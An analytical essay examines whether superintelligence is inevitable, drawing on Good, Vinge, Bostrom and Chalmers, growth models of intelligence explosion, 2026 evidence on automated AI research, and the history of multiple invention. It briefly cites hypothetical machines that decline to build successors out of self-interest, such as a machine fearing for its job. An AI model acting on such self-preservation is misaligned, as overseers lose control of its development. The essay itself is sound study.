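# Is superintelligence inevitable once a society is technologically advanced enough?

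## What the claim says, and how to state it so that it can be tested

Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some writers on technology hold that any society with enough knowledge and ambition will eventually build one. The everyday argument is that curious people want to know how things work, ambitious people want better tools, and each generation improves on the tools it inherited. Because thinking is among the most useful things people do, somebody will eventually build a tool that thinks, and later somebody will build one that thinks better than its makers. The inevitability claim, then, is that any society past a certain level of technology will build superintelligence unless something destroys that society first.

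Many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter whose tens of thousands of signatories want a prohibition on the work. If superintelligence is inevitable, a prohibition can only delay it, but if not, people could decide to do without it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders push, along with the story that only they can keep humanity safe. That may well explain why some people repeat the claim, but the claim could still be true. To test it, we first need to know what it asserts.

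### What counts as superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with others and judging wisely. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Companies and the scientific community achieve things that no individual could, but they do not qualify either, because their parts are not integrated enough to form one intellect. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Bostrom does not specify what a superintelligence must be made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue.

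Other writers set different thresholds for superintelligence. The open letter concerns systems much better than every human at essentially every cognitive task. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system to surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. A machine could meet the letter's threshold and still fall far short of Chalmers's, so two people who seem to disagree about whether superintelligence is coming may only be using different thresholds.

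The inevitability claim concerns an intelligence that somebody builds. Without that restriction, the claim could be true for a trivial reason. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and that culture develops too, so humanity might gradually become superintelligent without any machine. Chalmers, in a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, calculated that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points. That would make people very clever, but it falls far short of the difference between a mouse and a human. Given unlimited time, gradual improvement might get there, but this is hardly what anyone means by saying that an ambitious society will eventually build a better mind.

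### Good's machine and Vinge's question

The argument that one clever machine leads to a much cleverer one goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the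 money.

None of this amounts to a claim of inevitability. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also opened the monograph by saying that human survival depended on building it early, which implies that people could influence when it was built. He worried in particular about funding. He measured value in "keynes", a unit based on an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, but he doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of one, about 100 million pounds. Even that might be hard to raise, because the machine's value could not be proved until it existed. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine would not design its successor because it did not want to lose its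 job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked, "Is such progress avoidable?" He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which minds greater than human ones take over driving progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right. In that case, he expected that hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work, and that people would enjoy a golden age of gadgets while progress ended. But he thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is terrified of it,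 because whoever forbids an advance in automation gives a rival the advantage.

### Four readings of "inevitable"

Good and Vinge were already making different claims. Someone who says that superintelligence is coming may mean any of the following.

1. Possible: no law of nature rules it out, and some society could build it.
2. Likely soon: somebody will probably build it within a stated number of years.
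3. Certain if research continues: given enough time and no end to research, somebody will build it.
4. Certain whatever anyone does: no decision that people could take, alone or together, would keep it from coming.

Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. Good's forecast failed, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but one could still be inevitable. A person could also expect no such machine for a thousand years and still think it certain to come eventually.

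Someone can also consistently expect superintelligence soon and think that people can prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) says that the institute's researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. Yet the institute campaigns for an international halt, which would make little sense if its staff believed that no halt could work.

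*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is a current statement of the view that the outcome is certain whatever anyone does. Its subject is the full automation of human labour rather than superintelligence by name, and all three writers work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. Their position is technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and economic incentives settle the course of technology and that choice settles very little of it. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

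Barnett and colleagues grant that a ban can cause delay, but they put no upper limit on the delay. This concedes more than it may appear to, because a ban that every generation renews is the same as prevention for the people who live under it. And if an outcome can still be inevitable after a delay of any finite length, nothing anyone observes by any date could count against the claim. To be testable, the claim has to include a time period, or at least an explanation of why bans must end.

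An argument can move from "certain if research continues" to "certain whatever anyone does" within two sentences. In 2003, while considering whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, "it will likely be developed sooner or later". He immediately concluded that humanity will probably one day have to take the gamble of developing it "no matter what". The premise is a forecast of what people will do, and it is plausible because we expect laboratories to continue their research and somebody to use the results. But the conclusion is supposed to hold even if they don't. If the forecast is right because laboratories will keep competing, nothing follows about a world in which they stop. To reach his conclusion, Bostrom would need a further premise, that nobody could bring about such a world, and he does not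 supply one. Much of his practical advice depends on this step. He recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because if the gamble is coming anyway, it is better to take it before other dangerous technologies arrive.

A more charitable reading of the passage is that "we" perhaps means a single laboratory or country, and that someone else will go ahead if we do not. That may be true for one competitor among many. But just as an election needs some voters even though it doesn't need any particular one, superintelligence might not arrive if every competitor held back.

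### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers wrote out the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He uses "AI" for an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. In slightly different words from his, the argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
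2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious. Earlier writers had suggested that the whole process would take decades, whereas he put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at over one half.

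He gives two reasons for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people are getting better at simulating machines of every kind. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, ought to be able to produce it faster.

To get from AI to AI+, people need to make the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Reproduction, the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain, since a more detailed copy would not necessarily be more intelligent. Programmers can improve a learning algorithm, however, and Chalmers expects that anyone who can reach AI can reach it by some extendible method.

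The last premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Let the first AI+ exceed its designer's intelligence by some margin, δ. If each machine in the series can design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps will reach any level of intelligence, including superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that the thesis may fail. Suppose that a gain of 10 per cent makes possible a further gain of only 5 per cent, and that each later gain is half the one before. Intelligence then keeps increasing, but it approaches a limit about 21 per cent above its starting level.

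Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that machines could have more of. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require it to be. It requires only two abilities. The first can be used to create systems that have more of it, as when a program that is good at programming writes one that is better. The second is an ability that people care about and that increases along with the first. He regards it as an open question whether the abilities that matter do increase together.

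This leaves the phrase "absent defeaters", which occurs in every line. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names three kinds. The most obvious is disaster, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. The second is disinclination. Most people may not want the event as it comes closer, or an AI+ may be intelligent enough to see that a successor is not in its own interest. The third is active prevention, the use of legal, financial or military means to stop those who do want to go ahead. Good's story of the machine that feared for its job is a case of disinclination, and his worry about funds also fits, since Chalmers includes shortages of resources among the unfavourable circumstances that can act as defeaters. Chalmers thinks disinclination and prevention are more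 likely than disaster, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he adds that prevention might not succeed indefinitely.

Chalmers warns against defining a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence. The claim that superintelligence will come absent defeaters would then mean only that it will come unless something prevents it. The same is true of perpetual peace, so the conclusion would be nearly trivial. On his narrower definition, the argument can be wrong. If human beings are already close to the greatest intelligence that physics allows, or if the proportionality thesis is false, then the capacity to build AI++ never existed, and the argument fails because its premises are false, not because of a defeater. The boundary is blurred in places. If the energy for the last few steps runs out, one could call this an unfavourable circumstance or say that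 the capacity was missing all along. Chalmers does not think the blur matters for his purposes, but it would matter if a defender of the argument classified awkward cases as defeaters whenever they came up.

The everyday claim can be abused in the same way at two points. Imagine a society that has had computers for a thousand years and has not built superintelligence. A defender of the claim could say that the society was not advanced enough, or that a people who give up such a project have died in every way that counts. These replies would make the claim impossible to refute. So the level of technology has to be something we can recognise without knowing whether the society later builds superintelligence, such as the ability to manufacture programmable computers and keep improving them. Destruction has to mean that the society has come to an end, so a society that decides to stop and survives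 is a counterexample.

Chalmers's conclusion is much weaker than the inevitability claim. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humanity may well destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers answered, "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content with the limited conclusion. He was entitled to be, because his conclusion includes no estimate of how probable defeaters are. Someone could accept all of his premises, consider a permanent defeater as likely as not, and put the chance of superintelligence at about one half. The inevitability claim allows only one defeater, destruction. Anyone who makes it must also hold, beyond what Chalmers argued, that disinclination and prevention are never permanent, and that no disaster a society survives ends its work towards superintelligence.

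### The technological completion conjecture

Six years after writing "no matter what", Bostrom (2009) put forward a more careful version of the idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom defines "technology" very broadly, as useful information that people can pass on through culture, so language and double-entry bookkeeping both count. A possible technology is one consistent with physical law and the available materials.

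The idea behind the conjecture is that research funders can speed up one capability and delay another, but both will eventually arrive. The neglected one will come either by an indirect path or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the direct path so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This is weaker than determinism about the whole course of history. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, or might not happen at all, with a slow trickle of inventions instead.

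Because of the "if" clause, someone who expects research to stop before the list of capabilities is complete can accept the conjecture and still expect that nobody will ever build superintelligence. Bostrom makes this point himself, and his four families of human future include plateau and recurrent collapse. The word "effectively" means that a ten-year halt in research would not make the clause false, but a permanent collapse would.

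Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture itself could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people could have developed but never did, even though research in general continued.

That last case matters here because it is what the signatories of the open letter are asking for. They want to stop one kind of work while physics, medicine and most of computer science carry on. If such a prohibition held, the "if" clause would be true and the conjecture false. Bostrom argues that neglected capabilities arrive anyway because, as costs fall, somebody will eventually pick up even a low-priority technology. This argument doesn't fully cover a prohibition, under which inspectors would be looking for that person. Falling costs would make the inspectors' job harder, and perhaps eventually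 impossible, but that needs a separate argument.

Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. This distinction makes little practical difference for many technologies, but it is central here because a society could know how to build a superintelligence without having built one. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a society would become able to build one. Whether the society then does so depends on motives and circumstances, which are the subject of Chalmers's defeaters.

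### The premises of the everyday claim

The inevitability claim therefore depends on at least four premises, none of which is a matter of definition.

1. It can be built. Physics permits superintelligence, and beings like the members of the society are able to find out how to make it.
2. Such societies keep trying. Curiosity and ambition do not run out, and they go on pointing in this direction.
3. Rivalry defeats restraint. When some people hold back, others go ahead, and nobody manages to stop them all.
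4. No interruption lasts. After a war, a collapse or a period of prohibition, the work begins again, unless the society has come to an end.

The premise about rivalry differs slightly from the others. It is one reason to believe that prohibitions do not last, and the inevitability claim could be true without it. If the great powers agreed not to build superintelligence, kept the agreement for a century and then broke it, superintelligence would only be delayed. But people who think prohibition must fail usually think so because of rivalry, and without it they would need another reason why every prohibition ends.

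The premises also differ in how well they generalise to other societies. Physics is the same everywhere, so if human beings can build a superintelligence, that is fairly good evidence that others with comparable abilities could. Human motives and politics are weaker evidence about other societies, because the only technological society we know of is our own, and it may be unusually curious or quarrelsome. Since the claim is about any society, human beings building superintelligence would be only one instance in its favour, while a single society that was able to build it, survived and never did would refute it.

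The burden of proof is similarly uneven for the premise that no interruption lasts. Its defenders have to show that every interruption ends, while a critic needs only one that does not. But no one can observe that an interruption is permanent, only that it has lasted so far, which makes the critic's case hard to prove too.

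## Check whether superintelligence can be built

People's curiosity and competitiveness make no difference if they can't build a superintelligence. Physics has to permit one, and people have to be able to work out how to make it. Chalmers's argument that they can has three steps: AI reaches human level, then surpasses it, then far surpasses it. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

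According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine that people will one day be able to simulate. Philosophers have attacked every part of this argument. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that people are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could emulate human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

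Chalmers sets most of these objections aside. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, though one that uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If so, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. In reply to Searle and Block, Chalmers measures intelligence only by what a system does. A machine that out-thinks every scientist would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. His argument would fail if something non-physical steered the brain and nobody could copy it. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

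The evolutionary argument is that engineers with foresight should be able to produce what evolution produced without it. This argument faces a different doubt, that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers mentions this only in passing, but it deserves more weight, because anyone making the argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Still, luck mainly affects how long a blind search takes, and engineers can guide their search by studying working brains.

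Progress in AI has made much of this debate out of date. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. That definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. But the debate is now about which parts of expert work machines still do badly, and Gödel's theorem has little bearing on that question.

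Chalmers's argument that AI can go beyond the human level depends on a method that people can easily extend, and he expected machine learning to be one. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which their makers have kept extending. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of the software tasks its Claude models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

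Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Even if no series of small improvements leads beyond human intelligence, as a critic might argue, he adds that designers can sometimes see a promising design very different from existing ones and go straight to it. Data centres are also free of two limits on the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal and run on energy from food.

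### When each gain is smaller than the last

Getting far past the human level depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that the ability to design intelligence grows in step with intelligence. The table starts from a score of 100 for the best human and compares a constant gain of 10 per cent with Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, in which each gain is half the one before.

| Generations | Gain halves each time | Gain stays at 10 per cent |
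|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 121.0 |
| 3 | 118.4 | 133.1 |
| 5 | 120.6 | 161.1 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 259.4 |
| 49 | 121.4 | 10,672 |

The percentage gains in the halving series, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, never add up to more than 20. Even with compounding, a starting level of 100 never rises above about 121.4, however long the work continues. With a constant gain of 10 percent per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

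However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that total improvement can grow without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last, provided that the gains do not shrink too fast. For example, if the first generation adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 3.3, and the nth 10 divided by n, the total eventually passes any level. But doubling the human score takes more than 12,000 generations, or about 3,000 years at one every three months. After two generations, this series has reached 115 and the series with a ceiling 115.5, so an observer could not tell from the early figures which will level off.

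Ord's main result is that capability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time it takes to produce each generation shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he considers highly unlikely. This matters for forecasting such an explosion, but superintelligence is a finite level of capability, so a steady process could reach it without one.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is slight. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being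 able to design a computer, and that Turing's machines did not obviously design anything. These objections to the example seem right to me, but Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Bottlenecks also limit progress. However much engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm, the remaining tenth keeps the whole from running more than ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms all limit hardware. Projections of continued rapid growth also have a poor record. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity by 2026.

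His most interesting point is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. But whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, and the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Chalmers concedes that the problem is general, since a measure of intelligence on which his own argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. In any case, linear gains were enough for chess programs to surpass every human player.

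Thorstad disputes that there will be a long period of accelerating growth. He does not argue that superintelligence is physically impossible, so someone who expects it only eventually can accept nearly everything he says about speed. Evidence that the total gains approach a limit, as they do in the halving series, would weaken the inevitability claim.

The best available estimates come from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They model what happens once AI does all the research on AI software. If A is the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour, then

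dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With full automation, better software means proportionately more labour, so the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about a year and a half.

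These estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values at which progress slows down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which probably makes software research look more productive than it was. But even if the difference between λ and β were just as large in the other direction, each doubling would take 31 per cent longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 17 years. In this model, diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it. Chan and colleagues agree that computational and physical limits, which the model leaves out, must eventually impose a ceiling, but nobody knows how far off it is.

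The model also has a limitation that more data would not fix. Ord points out that software efficiency measures how many AI researchers a company can run, not how intelligent each one is. A million competent researchers would resemble the scientific community, which Bostrom does not count as a superintelligence. They might well discover how to build one, but the equation does not show that they would.

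### Is there a scale to climb?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but we don't consider squirrels smarter than people. Kelly thought human intelligence was also specialised, shaped by what our ancestors needed to survive. He argued that because engineering always involves trade-offs, a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He expected machines to exceed us in many ways, but he didn't expect any single machine to outperform us at everything we do.

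Current AI systems are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine qualifies if it far outdoes the best people in practically every field, even if its lead is larger in some fields than in others. Trade-offs between abilities would prevent this only if humans were already close to the best combination of abilities that any mind could have.

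Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum, or just below it. He argues that intelligence is probably finite because all physical quantities seem to be. That is plausible, but a finite limit could still be far above human intelligence, and machines have gone well past people in some kinds of reasoning since he wrote.

His objection to what he calls "thinkism" is more useful. Thinking alone will not cure cancer, because somebody has to run experiments, and biological processes are slow. The need for such experiments limits what a superintelligence could do once it existed. It limits AI research much less, since most experiments in that field are computations, though long training runs still take months.

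### The evidence at the end of 2026

Newport (2026) wrote in September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that "we have no idea how to create such machines". He doubts that superintelligent machines are possible, and thinks that, if they are, building them would still require many key innovations. In his view, making language models larger will not be nearly enough, and the idea that the models will work out the rest for themselves is a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

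He is right that nobody has a blueprint, but people often start building things before they know how to finish them. The need for many innovations suggests a long wait, but it doesn't show that they are out of reach. The claim that machines will supply some of them is also no longer only a trope, because there is now something to measure.

Mathematics is one measure of AI progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark's *Import AI 455* described early signs that AI could advance the subject. A team of mathematicians had used a Google Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they thought interesting. Another group had proved new results with very substantial help from Gemini. In September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics,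 so there is little room left on that benchmark to measure further progress.

In his May essay, Clark estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, meaning that a system could plausibly build its own successor. He thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and he found it a slightly discouraging sign that nothing more impressive had replaced Move 37, a Go program's famously surprising move from ten years before. But his estimate did not depend on such ideas, because he argued that most progress in AI comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that machines were already good at this.

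AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Clark himself warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI. In both fields, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so an AI can make millions of attempts and quickly find out which ones are correct. Nobody can tell it quickly and with certainty whether a research programme is worth ten years of work.

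AI's share of AI research has also grown quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. The second figure is more informative because writing code is only part of research.

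Anthropic describes an experiment in which human researchers and AI agents worked on the same problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Both groups tried to close the gap between how well the weak model performed alone and how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A team of AI agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

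AI models do less well in tests on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tries to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how it gave six models 11 realistic tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

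*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, in the November round, none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Models can solve nearly all of a hard mathematics benchmark and still fall short at Epoch's everyday work. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks often compare a model with earlier models rather than with people, and often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model specifically for the test. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how far models still have to go. Epoch's own results don't show whether the gap is closing either, because two rounds a month apart are too few to reveal a trend.

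Expert opinion from a year earlier was similarly divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for machines.

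Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had themselves watched earlier objections fail, and sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate to please investors. We cannot tell from this sample who was right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen to cover a range of opinions rather than at random, so their counts show which doubts experts had but not how common those doubts are.

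### A lasting barrier or a slow road

Most of the obstacles discussed so far would only delay superintelligence. If chips are scarce, companies can build more factories, and if data run out, researchers can look for methods that need less. Even in the most pessimistic future that Anthropic considers, progress stalls only until somebody invents a replacement for the architecture behind all current leading models. Such ideas have come years apart, which is slow for the industry but quick compared with the centuries that the inevitability claim allows.

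A lasting barrier would have to be a difficulty that nobody can divide into feasible steps, which Bostrom distinguishes from a goal that takes many steps, each of them feasible. For example, a safe might have ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 100 tries. If nothing happens until all ten are right, the thief may need ten billion. The second safe is no stronger than the first, but it gives no sign of progress, so a thief gains nothing from getting some of the dials right, and with enough dials would never open it.

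Human-level intelligence can be reached through gradual improvements. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it must have produced human intelligence through a long series of intermediate creatures, each able to survive and reproduce. No such history exists for intelligence beyond the human level. The only evidence we have comes from machines that already exceed people in particular fields, which improved by steps that their makers could measure.

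Three discoveries would count as evidence of a lasting barrier. Researchers might find a physical or mathematical limit on intelligence only slightly above the human level. They might find that, whichever method they try, gains shrink so quickly that their total approaches a limit, as in the halving series. Or they might find that some necessary ability, perhaps the judgement to choose which problems are worth working on, does not improve however much computing, data and human ingenuity they devote to it. A few years without progress would not be enough, because AI has recovered from long disappointments before. The failure would have to persist across different methods, and ideally come with an explanation of why no method could work.

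Nobody has found anything of this sort, so there is a strong case that people can build machines that outperform them in most intellectual work, and a good but weaker case that they can build a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The case is weakest for Chalmers's threshold, a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, because reaching it requires gains to continue far beyond anything measured so far. The strongest sceptical position is therefore that machine intelligence has a ceiling somewhere between the first and last of these levels.

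## Check whether curiosity and ambition are enough: the evidence of history

Even if physics allows superintelligence, people have to keep working towards it. People who call it inevitable usually assume that curiosity and ambition will be enough to drive that work. Nobody has watched another society try to build a thinking machine, so the evidence has to come from older inventions. We can check how reliably they arrived and whether societies with many clever, ambitious people ever failed to make them.

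### The case for convergence

Barnett and colleagues, the determinists at Mechanize, rely on two patterns. One is that several people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

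The other pattern is that isolated societies arrive at similar techniques. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Aztecs and Europeans both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, wove cotton, used currency and paid taxes to a bureaucracy under a monarch. Barnett and colleagues conclude that technologies form a tree in which each depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it.

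The argument from simultaneous invention is at least two centuries old. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published in 1922 by the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, lists about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes sunspots, which four astronomers reported in 1611, and natural selection. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observed that the idea's own history confirmed it, because historians, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all rediscovered it over the previous century and a half.

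Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who did most to develop the idea, held that all scientific discoveries are potentially multiple, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. But he thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a passage about seventeenth-century England in which he also takes as given "the routine of fulfilling certain types of needs by technologic invention", along with an expanding capitalist economy. His claim of inevitability therefore applies to a society already in the habit of inventing things, and he did not say that every society acquires that habit.

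### Apples that nobody picks

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model of multiple discovery that requires no inevitability at all. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men, each of whom reaches up and grasps one apple at random. Some apples will have several hands on them and others none. If the average number of hands per apple is λ, the share of apples with exactly k hands is close to the Poisson formula

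P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

and the share that nobody touches is e^(−λ). The table gives the result per 1,000 apples for an average of one and an average of three, next to the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and his assistants collected.

| Independent finders | Average of one | Average of three | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 50 | not countable |
| 1 | 368 | 149 | not counted |
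| 2 | 184 | 224 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 224 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 168 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 84 | 11 |

If possible inventions have one finder each on average, about 37 per cent are made once, 26 per cent more than once, and 37 per cent never. If they have three, only 5 per cent are never made. Merton's cases look much more like the pattern for one finder than the pattern for three. We should therefore expect a long list of multiple discoveries in a world where more than a third of possible inventions are never made.

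The top row is the one that matters for inevitability, but historians can't fill it in. They can count inventions made by one person or by five, but an invention that nobody made leaves no record. Even a long list of multiples includes only successes, so it can't show that inventions always arrive.

Even the second row is hard to interpret, because once somebody publishes a discovery, nobody else has much reason to make it, and we rarely learn whether a second finder was on the way. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online discussion, points out that the exceptions are discoveries that people ignored for a long time, such as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Mendel presented them in 1865, and other biologists found them again in 1900. Mendel therefore apparently made little difference to the history of biology, which favours determinism, although the rediscovery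 took 35 years.

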